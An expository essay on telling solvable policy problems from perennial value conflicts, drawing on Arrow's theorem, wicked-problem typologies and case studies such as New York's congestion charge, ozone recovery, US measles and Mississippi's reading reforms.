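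In the preface to a volume on values, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also concluded that an analyst can add up the costs and benefits of a dam or an oil refinery without resolving a true conflict between values. To include a flooded valley, the analyst has to put a price on it, and the two sides disagree about the price. Some people will refuse to price it at all, as some participants did in experiments on sacred values in other disputes.

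### Three voters and three options

Even a vote among three people may not produce a stable answer to a conflict of ends that experts cannot settle. Suppose a three-member council has money left over and can spend it on a library, spend it on the police or return it as a tax cut. The members rank the options as follows.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
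| Ana | Library | Police | Tax cut |
| Ben | Police | Tax cut | Library |
| Carol | Tax cut | Library | Police |

Ana and Carol prefer the library to the police, so the library wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the police to the tax cut, but Ben and Carol prefer the tax cut to the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, although each councillor's own ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this possibility in 1785.

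Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. If the council first votes between the library and the police, the library wins and then loses to the tax cut. If it starts with the police and the tax cut, the police win and then lose to the library. Whatever the council decides, two of its three members would prefer another option, so a majority could reopen the question at the next meeting even if no one has changed their mind.

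In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that more elaborate voting rules cannot reliably avoid such trouble. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters into one ranking for the whole group, with at least three options to rank. He wanted any such rule to meet these conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings, and the group's ranking must never go round in a circle.
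- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too.
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter may be a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. A points system never produces a cycle, but it breaks the condition about pairs of options. Suppose a council of five gives two points to each member's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Three members rank the library first, the police second and the tax cut third. The other two rank the police first, the tax cut second and the library third. The police win with seven points, against six for the library and two for the tax cut. If the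 mayor withdraws the tax cut and each member gives one point to the better of the two remaining options, the library wins by three to two, even though no member has changed their mind about the library or the police.

Arrow's theorem supports Rittel and Webber's complaint that social science has found no formula for what is best for society as a whole, but it does not show that every vote leads to a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other option. The many changes in America's top tax rate are therefore weak evidence of cycling, because the middle voter's favourite rate may have changed.

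Cycles are more likely when people are dividing something up. If three districts share a fixed grant by majority vote, any division can lose to another. Two can split the money between themselves, but the third can then offer one of them a larger share.

Arrow's rules also use only people's rankings, not how strongly they feel. The theorem would not apply to a government that could measure strength of feeling on a scale that meant the same for everyone and add up the scores. Berlin would have doubted that one scale could capture everything people value.

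The theorem also does not explain why values conflict or why such conflicts last. Three friends choosing a restaurant can end up in a voting cycle over a difference of taste. A country where 60% of voters support abortion rights and 40% oppose them has a clear majority, but the conflict may last for decades.

### What governments do instead

Governments still have to act on conflicts that they cannot solve. Rittel and Webber recommended that planners treat their work as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the remedy. In *Managing value conflict in public policy*, Thacher and Rein (2004) studied how governments already handle such conflicts in policy on crime, retirement and refugees. They found that officials use other strategies besides trading off competing values, which scholars had usually assumed they did.

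A government can handle conflicting values by assigning each one to a different institution. Many countries have an environment ministry to protect nature, while other ministries promote farming and industry. Every value then has a committed defender, and each official has a clear task. This makes sense when the tasks separate cleanly and each profession knows its job. It works badly for policing, because the same officers have to control crime and respect people's liberty. The conflict can also return when two ministries have to deal with the same river.

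Another strategy is to cycle between values, emphasising one until resistance builds up and then turning to the other. Police departments often concentrate on fighting crime until their relations with the community suffer, then work on those relations until people complain about crime. Cycling lets a department focus on one aim at a time, and it may get better at both if it remembers what it learned in each phase. This is reasonable only if the neglected value can recover. A police force can rebuild trust, with difficulty, but a government that cuts down an ancient forest cannot later go back to protecting it.

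Officials can also reason from past cases. A police officer deciding how much force to use, or a government deciding whether to intervene in a refugee crisis, can compare the situation with earlier ones instead of applying a general rule. People who disagree about principles can often still agree that two cases are alike. This strategy suits problems where the details vary widely and the person deciding knows those details well. It takes time and skill, and two officials may pick different precedents for the same situation.

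Thacher and Rein argue that each of these strategies can be rational in some institutions, even without a common scale for the values. Chang's account of parity also allows a sensible choice without a ranking. But governments can also use these strategies on a problem they could have solved. Albany might have cycled for decades between spending more on its typhoid patients and saving money instead of filtering its water.

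In *Public Policy Values* (2009), Jenny Stewart, a policy scholar and former Australian public servant, writes that many administrative routines are in effect ways to avoid value conflicts that would otherwise paralyse people. She adds hybridisation, incrementalism and bias to Thacher and Rein's list of strategies, bringing the total to six.

*Hybridisation* means letting policies or practices that serve different values exist side by side. Sustainable development, for example, combines environmental protection with economic growth. Supporters of either aim can accept it, so it is useful when a government needs broad agreement and its staff are free to find ways to serve both. Otherwise it gives little guidance, for instance to an official who must approve or refuse a new mine.

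*Incrementalism* means shifting the emphasis from one value to another in small steps. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, mostly in steps of two months per year of birth, with the full increase applying only to people born in 1960 or later. Small steps are sensible when a sudden change would provoke a fight the government could not manage, or when the government does not know enough to move quickly. Rittel and Webber warned that small steps can also make a deeper problem harder to fix. For instance, computerising an office's existing procedures may save money but make the office harder to reorganise later.

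*Bias* means choosing one value over the others. Officials then know exactly what to do, and citizens know what to expect. It makes most sense for the limits that Berlin thought no government should cross, such as the ban on declaring people guilty without a trial, because a court that weighed each defendant's right to a trial against the cost of holding one would soon stop protecting people.

Bias toward some values is dangerous when the neglected ones matter in individual cases. The Netherlands adopted strict laws against benefit fraud, and its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many had to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of small mistakes on a form. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

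## Why most problems contain both kinds, and how to separate the parts

Many policy scholars think the mix of solvable and perennial parts varies from problem to problem, so they accept neither the designers' view nor the pluralists' as a general rule.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a mixture of this sort, so a government could not have got a useful answer by asking whether it was a technical or a political problem. In June 2026 Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco published a typology that sorts problems by how complicated the underlying system is and how far the people involved disagree. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), gives a pandemic example of each type. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was a manageable task with a clear goal. Allocating hospital resources also had a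 clear goal, but planners needed models because so many things affected one another. Rules on remote work were easy to understand, but people wanted different things from them. Protecting the public's mental health was both hard to understand and contested.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

In 1995 the Dutch policy scholars Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe sorted problems by how far people agree about information and about values. In *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design* (2018), Hoppe defines a problem as a gap between what is and what ought to be. People may be sure or unsure about what is, and may agree or disagree about what ought to be, which gives four types of problem.

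| | People agree on the values | People disagree about the values |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is fairly certain | Structured: piping clean water into a city | Moderately structured: isolating carriers of a disease against their will |
| Knowledge is uncertain | Moderately structured: teaching every child to read | Unstructured: reducing poverty |

In *The social and political construction of public policy problems*, Hoppe (2011) compares a structured problem to a puzzle whose pieces fit together in only one way. He puts clean water, sewers and much of medicine in this group, and says officials can usually treat such problems as routine administration. Nearly everyone wants the same result from reading lessons, but teachers disagree about how to get it. A health officer may know exactly how an infection spreads and still have to weigh a patient's liberty against other people's safety, a dilemma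 Hoppe illustrates with HIV. People disagree about both the causes of poverty and what the rest of society owes the poor.

Problems can change type, as typhoid did once people knew how it spread. The economist Herbert Simon argued that most well-structured problems began as badly structured ones, which professionals spent years breaking into manageable pieces.

The table has two weaknesses for telling solvable problems from perennial ones. One is that Hoppe counts interests along with norms and values, so Oxford's dispute over who should pay for the drains belongs in the same column as a dispute over personal liberty. Cheap loans ended the dispute over the drains, but they would do nothing to settle one over liberty.

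Hoppe also sorts problems by what policymakers perceive, and policymakers have reasons to perceive agreement. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull describe a pull towards structured problems that is "almost like 'gravity'", because powerful people take advantage of everyone's wish for simplicity. For example, officials looking for somewhere to burn hazardous waste may spend years proving that a site is safe, but another safety study will not persuade neighbours who mainly object to industry producing the waste at all.

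### Three scales instead of two boxes

Brian Head prefers scales to boxes. Head (2008), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, rates a problem as low, moderate or high on each of three:

- *Complexity* is the number of parts a problem has and how much they depend on one another.
- *Uncertainty* is how little people know about the risks and about the consequences of acting.
- *Divergence* is how far the parties differ in their viewpoints, values and strategic aims.

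He keeps the word "wicked" for problems that rate high on complexity, uncertainty and disagreement, which is one of 27 possible combinations. A new government computer system can be very complex and uncertain, but once its owner and main users agree on what they want, they leave the rest to technicians. A freeway also needs a lot of engineering, but residents and drivers disagree about both the goal and the method. Uncertainty can even unite people. Fear of a foreign attack may rally a country behind strong action even when an attack is unlikely.

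Only one of Head's three scales, divergence, has much to do with whether a problem is perennial. Whether to execute murderers is a fairly simple question, yet people have argued about it for centuries, so a perennial problem need not be wicked in Head's sense. His divergence scale also combines differences in values with differences in strategy, so a party holding out for a better deal gets the same rating as one that wants a different kind of society.

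### How far science-heavy problems are political

In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head (2017) argue against assuming that scientific problems are solvable and social ones perennial. They support this with three disputes in which scientists had supplied plenty of evidence.

Nearly all climate scientists agreed that human activity was warming the planet, but governments had made very little progress against it. American and European governments had the same research on genetically modified food but adopted opposite policies. About 90% of American soybeans were genetically modified, and the United States did not enforce labelling. The European Union required labels and in effect restricted imports from 1999 to 2010, although European scientists had concluded that the products posed no serious health risk. American regulators also ignored inconvenient science, often letting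 farmers carry on despite expert warnings that crops engineered to produce their own pesticide might breed resistant insects.

The third dispute was over hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers force liquid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. It helped the American industry raise its estimate of recoverable natural gas by 35% between 2006 and 2009. Quebec imposed a moratorium on shale gas exploration before it had any gas industry, even though its revenue from mining was falling. In principle scientists could measure the hazards to health and water, but Newman and Head found that values influenced policy more than facts did.

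Newman and Head conclude that all policy problems have wicked tendencies and that better information alone cannot remove them. Their cases support the second claim better than the first, because they chose three famous controversies and left out scientific problems that people have stopped arguing about, such as typhoid in Albany's water. Differences in values may not have caused all the trouble in their cases, either. Governments that agree completely about the climate may each want the others to pay for cutting emissions, which is the failure Olson described. European farmers also had to compete with American ones, so the two sides had different interests as well as different attitudes to risk.

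Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts to see how many problems fit Rittel and Webber's description. The experts found few problems, if any, with every attribute on the list. An earlier expert survey from the University of Gothenburg gave a similar impression. Asked how wicked environmental and social problems are in general, the experts rated both at around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not consider environmental problems more wicked than social ones, although writers on wicked problems often treat climate change as the standard example.

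The survey measured what experts believe, and its main result partly reflects how long the list is. If a difficult problem had an 80% chance of showing each of the ten properties, and the chances were independent, it would show all ten only about 11% of the time. The properties probably tend to occur together, which would raise the figure, but very few problems could meet all ten conditions. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the list is a poor way to sort problems, although the individual properties can help people design solutions. For instance, a government that knows a step is irreversible can try it in one town first.

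Every problem can be somewhat wicked even if almost none is completely so. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos complain that Rittel and Webber's criteria are so vague that they could cover nearly all of society's problems or hardly any, depending on how one reads them. They also think Rittel and Webber underrated social science. Since Rittel and Webber wrote, economists have run field experiments on how to reduce poverty, work for which Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared a Nobel prize in 2019. Such experiments can show which programme raises incomes most, which reduces the uncertain part of a problem even when another part is contested.

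### When a technological fix will work

In 1974 the economist Richard Nelson suggested that equalising children's achievement at school might be far harder than sending a spacecraft to the moon. In 2008 he and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, published three rules in *Nature* for judging where a technological fix will work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains how they illustrated the rules with vaccines and the teaching of reading.

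Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine has much the same effect in a badly run clinic as in a good one, so vaccination succeeds in the United States despite what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. But a reading scheme works only through a teacher, who may have little training and thirty-five pupils.

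A technological fix also needs effects that people can judge by criteria hardly anyone disputes. Parents, doctors, insurers and manufacturers find it easier to work together when they can all see a vaccine's benefit. Some people have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds from the beginning, but vaccines kept improving, which answered many of the objections about safety and effectiveness. By contrast, no method of teaching reading had become dominant for long by 2008, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century.

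The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial and error more than two hundred years ago, so later scientists had something definite to improve. Reading researchers, by contrast, were still trying to explain how children learn.

This last rule would have been bad advice in the 1790s, when there was no vaccine to improve. It suits a government that wants results within a few years, and Sarewitz presents it that way. He says officials should describe research on problems that don't meet the rules as a long-term effort that may well come to nothing.

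Many problems that fail the rules are still solvable rather than perennial. The rules separate problems that a device can fix from problems that need some other remedy. Parents who fight over reading methods, for example, all want their children to read, so they would know a solution if they saw one.

### Four tests

Four questions can help separate the solvable parts of a problem from the perennial ones, though each can lead to a wrong answer. The first three draw on the literature, while the fourth question and the use of all four together are a synthesis.

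*Would the rivals accept the same end state?* This question follows from Rittel and Webber's point that a tame problem has a recognisable finish, and from Sarewitz and Nelson's demand for criteria that nobody disputes. The answer is misleading when the end state is vague. People agree that they want safe streets and fair taxes, but disagree when somebody proposes a particular speed limit or tax rate. The question can also make a solvable problem look perennial, because people may reject a good settlement in the hope of paying less for it, as Oxford did with its drains.

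One way to separate the parts is to ask whether the dispute would survive agreement on the facts. Berlin and Schön both reasoned in this way, and so do scholars who use the two-by-two table. Nobody can make a whole country agree on the facts and then watch what happens, so the answer is a guess about how other people think. People are tempted to guess that their opponents are merely ignorant. They also choose facts that suit their side. Head (2022), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, cites research in which more evidence did not moderate politicians' partisan bias. Somebody who gives up one factual objection may find another, so a long argument about facts can hide a conflict of values. A dispute can also survive agreement on the facts because one side stands to lose money, in which case compensation may end it.

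*Is there an option that is better for everyone?* Economists ask this routinely, and Roth and colleagues built kidney exchange around it. If such an option exists, the parties have not yet reached the trade-off frontier, where one can gain only if another loses. People may answer "no" only because nobody has thought of the option yet, or wrongly answer "yes" because they have left somebody out, such as a kidney patient who has no willing donor.

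One way to separate the parts is to ask whether the dispute has returned under different regimes and technologies. If people have argued about the same thing under both kings and parliaments, or with both horses and cars, a better machine or constitution is unlikely to end the argument. But typhoid also persisted under many governments before anyone knew how it spread, so a problem's persistence alone proves little. The comparison can also mislead, because two disputes with the same name may be about different things, and it can't be made for a new dispute, which has no history to examine.

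When the answers conflict, the question about facts should usually count for most, because it comes straight from the definition of a value conflict.

The tests work better on a narrow question than on a whole policy field, but people can split a problem too far. Head warns in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* that breaking a wicked problem into small projects does not tame it. The parts affect one another, and a list of projects can leave out what people were arguing about.

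### New York's congestion charge

Since January 5, 2025, most car drivers have had to pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and less at night. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, collects the money and borrows against it. A 2019 state law requires the charge to support $15 billion of investment in public transport.

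The MTA counted about 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge, a fall of around 11%. A prediction that drivers would pay and keep coming in the same numbers would therefore have been factually wrong. The charge also raised more than $500 million, roughly what the MTA had forecast. This part of the policy satisfies all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. A toll discourages driving without changing attitudes to cars, cameras can count the vehicles, and engineers had decades of experience with electronic tolls.

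The end state is harder to agree on. Few people like traffic jams, but the charge is meant to pay for trains as well as clear the streets, and these aims can conflict. A toll that deterred nobody would raise plenty of money without reducing traffic, but if it were high enough to keep out every car, it would raise nothing.

The conflict between the two aims soon led to a lawsuit. In February 2025 the federal transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew the previous administration's approval of the toll. He objected that New York had set it mainly to raise money and that drivers had no free road into the zone. The MTA sued the same day. In May 2025 a federal judge, Lewis Liman, barred the federal government from retaliating against New York while the case continued, and drivers have kept paying. A court can decide whether Duffy had the power to withdraw the approval, but not whether a driver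 from New Jersey ought to help pay for the subway.

The charge leaves some people worse off, at least before the MTA spends the money. If it saves a driver ten minutes each way, the $9 toll works out at $27 per hour saved, so drivers who value their time at less than that lose and those who value it more gain. People who stop driving in also lose something, since they used to think the trip was worth making. Bus passengers get a faster journey without paying the toll. Economists reply that the revenue can compensate the losers, and better trains may do so for many of them. But a commuter who lives far from any station will get little from a new subway line.

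Governor Kathy Hochul's changes of mind suggest that much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In June 2024 she suspended a planned $15 toll weeks before it was due to start, saying that it would cost working people too much. She brought it back at $9 in November, just after the election. Researchers discovered nothing in those five months that would explain the difference. Hochul had changed how much she was willing to charge drivers, or how much she thought voters would accept.

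New Yorkers have argued for more than a century about whether drivers should pay to enter Manhattan, even as the technology for collecting tolls changed from booths to cameras. Mayor William Gaynor abolished the tolls on the city's East River bridges in 1911. A plan to restore them failed in the 1970s, and Mayor Michael Bloomberg's proposal for a congestion charge failed in the state legislature in 2008.

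Stockholm's experience suggests that part of the opposition to congestion charges is about facts. Only about a third of residents supported a charge before a seven-month trial in 2006. Traffic into and out of the central area fell by about a fifth during the trial, and a majority of the city's voters then chose to keep the charge. The centre-right parties that had opposed it also kept it, but directed the revenue to new roads. The trial largely settled whether a charge would reduce traffic, but politicians still disagreed about how to use the money.

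In New York, too, the design has settled whether a toll can reduce traffic and raise money. People still dispute how high the toll should be, who should be exempt and how the revenue should be spent. They can reopen these disputes at each planned increase, to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Head's warning about splitting problems applies here because the toll's level determines the traffic, the revenue and the burden on drivers, so New York cannot leave traffic to its engineers and only fairness to its politicians.

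### Whether classification is itself political

Robert Hoppe does not think his four types describe problems in themselves. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Turnbull and Hoppe (2018) reject the idea of wicked problems altogether. They explain a problem's difficulty by the political distance between the people inquiring into it, which includes differences in their interests, institutions and ideas. On this view, a problem is highly intractable only while people remain too far apart to reach even a partial answer. Replacing the two categories with a sliding scale does not resolve Hoppe's objection, because he thinks intractability comes from how people behave towards one another.

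Hoppe and Turnbull add that a problem counts as structured only as long as a dominant group defines it that way. A surprise or a shift in power can reopen it. Calling a problem technical is therefore a political act, since it implies that only experts have something to contribute.

The policy theorist Carol Bacchi objects to the labels "wicked" and "tame" for similar reasons. In a 2018 post on her website, she draws on Marlon Barbehön, who argues that people who think a problem is naturally complex and urgent will expect officials to manage it forever rather than solve it. The urgency can also become an excuse for quick decisions that bypass democratic procedure. Problems that officials call tame become routine, so hardly anyone examines them. Bacchi would rather ask how people came to describe something as a certain kind of problem, and what political effects that description has.

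Labels do serve political purposes. An Oxford ratepayer who did not want a higher bill had a good reason to call the drainage problem hopeless. Duffy's case against New York depended partly on describing the toll as a way to raise money, while the toll's supporters preferred to talk about traffic.

But a label can serve somebody's purpose and still be accurate. Typhoid killed people in Albany whatever officials called the problem. Hoppe himself accepts that some definitions are better than others, and says that policymakers can solve the "wrong problem" when their definition does not match what other people experience. To detect a mismatch, somebody has to ask those people whether they would accept the policymakers' solution, which is very close to asking whether the rivals share an end state.

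If Hoppe, Turnbull and Bacchi are right, the four tests cannot reveal the permanent nature of a problem. They can still show who disagrees with whom, and about what, at a particular time. Whoever applies the tests then has to put the questions about end states and facts to the people involved, including those whom officials would rather not consult. A trial like Stockholm's can check some of the answers.

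Looking for an option that is better for everyone also still works, but only after the parties agree who counts as "everyone" and what matters to them. Once they do, it is no longer a political question whether one road layout is both faster and safer than another. The test from history is weakened most, because somebody has to decide that a quarrel over bridge tolls in 1911 and a quarrel over congestion in 2025 are the same dispute, and a person who wants to call the problem perennial will easily see a resemblance.

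Hoppe advises policy designers to treat every problem as unstructured at first, and to spend up to half of their analysis and design time on finding the right problem. This is a sensible precaution against officials who call a question technical to keep other people out of it. But when the problem is solvable, the precaution delays the solution, which can do harm. If the filters caused the drop in deaths in Albany's first year of cleaner water, each further year of discussion would have led to about sixty more deaths.

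## Whether solved problems stay solved and perennial ones ever end

Calling a problem solvable or perennial is a prediction, so one way to check it is to see what happens later. People have had decades to follow the ozone layer, measles, reading lessons and the American civil service, and centuries to see what came after Europe's wars of religion.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use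 of CFCs by about the end of the century.

Agreement was easier because few companies made CFCs and the largest stood to gain from replacing them. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain that DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont fought regulation in the 1970s. The American ban on CFC sprays left the industry with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would not buy them while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. In 1986, after its own scientists concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer, the company endorsed international limits.

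Besides DuPont's interests, Maxwell and Briscoe give weight to public alarm about the ozone hole and to the threat of stricter American rules. DuPont itself wanted a slower transition than the American government did. But hardly anyone cared whether CFCs or the new chemicals kept their food cold. Refrigerator makers could accept the new chemicals' higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

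Each country still had a reason to let the others bear the expense. To counter this, the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban trade in products made with them. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 1 for every member that stops trading with it. With five members, staying out costs only 5, so the country stays out, but with fifteen it costs 15, so the country joins and gives the next one even more reason to follow. The threat works only after enough countries have joined for other reasons, so the Protocol would take effect only once at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

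World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). The OECD counts the funding arrangements and the procedure for progressively tightening limits among the main innovations of the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply, so the members have not split over the bill as Oxford once did. In November 2026 the parties agreed a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, and the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

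The same approach is harder to apply to the climate. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did none of these. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level but was about 30% above that target in 2005. Barrett doubts that strong trade penalties would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty. Calculating the emissions behind every traded product would also be difficult, since two identical goods from one country may have been made with very different sources of electricity.

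The ozone layer has not fully recovered. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which about 230 scientists from 30 countries helped to prepare and review for the treaty's members, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026. This year's Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, so one year's measurement is a poor guide to the trend.

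A loophole in the treaty is a greater concern. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because the negotiators expected this use to shrink and only 0.5% of the chemicals to leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. If this continues, the chemicals over the middle latitudes will fall to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066, which delays an end state that nobody disputes.

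### Measles in the United States

Before a vaccine became available in 1963, measles infected an estimated three to four million Americans a year, with 400 to 500 reported deaths. In 2000 the United States declared the disease eliminated, meaning no chain of infection within the country had lasted for twelve months. The Pan American Health Organization withdrew that status on November 17, 2026, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). By then, one chain had lasted more than a year. EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026) adds that Mexico and Bolivia also lost their status, and that the United States must produce a corrective plan before it can regain its own.

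The return of measles began with an outbreak in west Texas in January 2025, which infected 762 people and killed two unvaccinated children. The United States had more than 2,200 cases that year. In 2026 it had 5,412 by November 12, the most since 1991, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO panel finds US lost measles elimination status, KFF Health News reports* (2026). States had reported ten deaths. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) puts measles vaccination among kindergartners at 92.4%, down from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year.

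This small decline matters because measles spreads easily. On the usual estimates, one patient would infect at least twelve other people if nobody were immune, and two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of those who get them. If 95.2% of a population is vaccinated, about 7.7% can still catch measles. Each patient then infects 12 × 0.077, or about 0.92 others, and outbreaks die out. At 92.4%, about 10.4% can catch it, each patient infects about 1.24 others, and outbreaks grow. Vaccination is less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. In Gaines County, where the Texas outbreak was concentrated, only about 82% of kindergartners had the vaccine.

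A conflict of values explains part of the decline. Between 2019–20 and 2024–25, kindergarten coverage fell by 2.7 percentage points, while the share of children with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose by 1.1 points, from 2.5% to 3.6%. Even if every new exemption covered measles, more than half of the decline would have other causes, such as missed appointments and schools that let children enrol without complete records. Parents also seek exemptions for different reasons. A parent who believes the false claim that the vaccine causes autism is mistaken about a fact. But Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, compared the state's school vaccine mandates to slavery when he announced in September 2025 that he wanted to end them all. He said the government had no right to tell people what to put in their bodies, an objection that a better study of vaccine safety would not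 answer.

An earlier resurgence of measles had a simpler remedy, because few parents had to change their minds about vaccination. Between 1989 and 1991 about 55,000 Americans caught the disease, many of them young children in poor city neighbourhoods who had never been vaccinated. Doctors began to recommend a second dose, and Congress set up a programme to pay for vaccines for children whose families could not afford them.

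Today's remedy, ending exemptions from school vaccine requirements, is more divisive. After an outbreak that began at Disneyland, California passed a 2015 law abolishing religious and personal exemptions, and the share of its kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from about 90% to about 96% in two years. States can therefore reverse the decline if they are willing to overrule parents. The conflict over values probably does more to explain why vaccination rates have not recovered than why they fell.

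Daniel Sarewitz, who had used vaccines as his model of a technological fix, wrote in 2021 that their power to do good "even trumps politics". In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he pointed out that teachers, parents, doctors and drug companies had all come to support vaccination for schoolchildren. Four years later the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, as health secretary. Vaccines still worked as well as Sarewitz thought, but their effectiveness did less to protect the agreement to use them than he had expected.

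### Reading in Mississippi

Reading instruction has become a more solvable problem since 2008, when Sarewitz and Nelson used it as their example of one that research had not solved. In 2013 Mississippi passed a law that gave schools reading coaches, required regular tests for young pupils and made most third-graders who failed a reading test repeat the year. The state also trained its teachers in phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds. Its fourth-graders then rose from near the bottom of the state rankings to ninth on the national reading test.

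| Average reading score in public schools | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, fourth grade | 209 | 219 |
| United States, fourth grade | 221 | 214 |
| Mississippi, eighth grade | 253 | 253 |
| United States, eighth grade | 266 | 257 |

In 2025 the statisticians Howard Wainer, Irina Grabovsky and Daniel Robinson argued in the magazine *Significance* that much of the rise was an illusion, because a state that keeps its weakest readers in third grade removes them from that year's fourth-grade test. But most of them reach fourth grade a year later, which greatly weakens the objection. Suppose 90 children in a group of 100 average 215 and the other ten average 150, for an overall average of 208.5. In the first year of the policy, the school holds back the ten, and the fourth-grade average rises to 215. The next year another ten stay behind, but the first ten arrive. If the extra year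 has raised their average to 170, the overall average is 210.5, two points above where it started. Mississippi's rise was ten points, and even before 2013 the state made many young children repeat a year, so holding children back probably explains only a small part of it.

The extra year also seems to help children learn. Kirsten Slungaard Mumma and Marcus Winters compared Mississippi third-graders who barely failed the test with others who barely passed. Those who repeated the year scored much higher in English in sixth grade, although they were also a year older by then.

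The eighth-grade scores are better evidence for the sceptics. Mississippi's eighth-graders scored no higher in 2024 than in 2013, even though the newer group had gone through the reformed early grades. Their scores held steady while the national average fell nine points, so they may have gained something. But teaching children to read well at nine may not be enough to make them good readers at thirteen.

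Louisiana adopted similar policies and rose from fiftieth in fourth-grade reading in 2019 to sixteenth in 2024, which makes it less likely that the first state's gains were a statistical accident. Part of the problem looks solvable with methods that other states can copy. It is harder to decide whether to hold a child back, because a parent may accept all the evidence and still think better scores aren't worth separating an eight-year-old from friends.

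### Who controls the civil service

In *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration* (1956), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman described a problem that kept coming back. He argued that Americans had wanted three things from their government's administration, and that pursuing one of them eventually left people dissatisfied with how little they had of the others:

- *Representativeness* means that officials answer to the voters or their elected legislators.
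- *Neutral competence* means that trained officials do the work by professional standards, whichever party is in power.
- *Executive leadership* means that a president, governor or mayor can direct the whole administration.

After their experience with royal governors, Americans gave most power to legislatures, and later elected many officials directly. Winning parties also gave government jobs to their supporters, which led to corruption and incompetence. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, and in 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs. Reformers also set up independent boards to keep politicians away from sensitive work. This fragmented the government, so later reformers tried to strengthen the chief executive. In 1921 Congress made the president responsible for proposing a single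 federal budget, and in 1937 a committee under Louis Brownlow recommended giving the president more staff and more control over the agencies. Herbert Kaufman thought that all three values behind these reforms (representativeness, neutral competence and executive leadership) were always present and only the emphasis shifted.

Recent events fit the later part of his story fairly well. In October 2020 President Donald Trump created Schedule F, a job category that would have made it easier to dismiss career officials who influence policy. President Joe Biden abolished it in January 2021, and Trump revived it in January 2025. The government's personnel office completed the new rules in February 2026 and estimated that they would cover about 50,000 posts. Trump has also claimed more control over independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, and he dismissed two of its members in March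 2025. Supporters say voters elected the president to run the government, while opponents say officials who can easily lose their jobs will stop giving honest advice.

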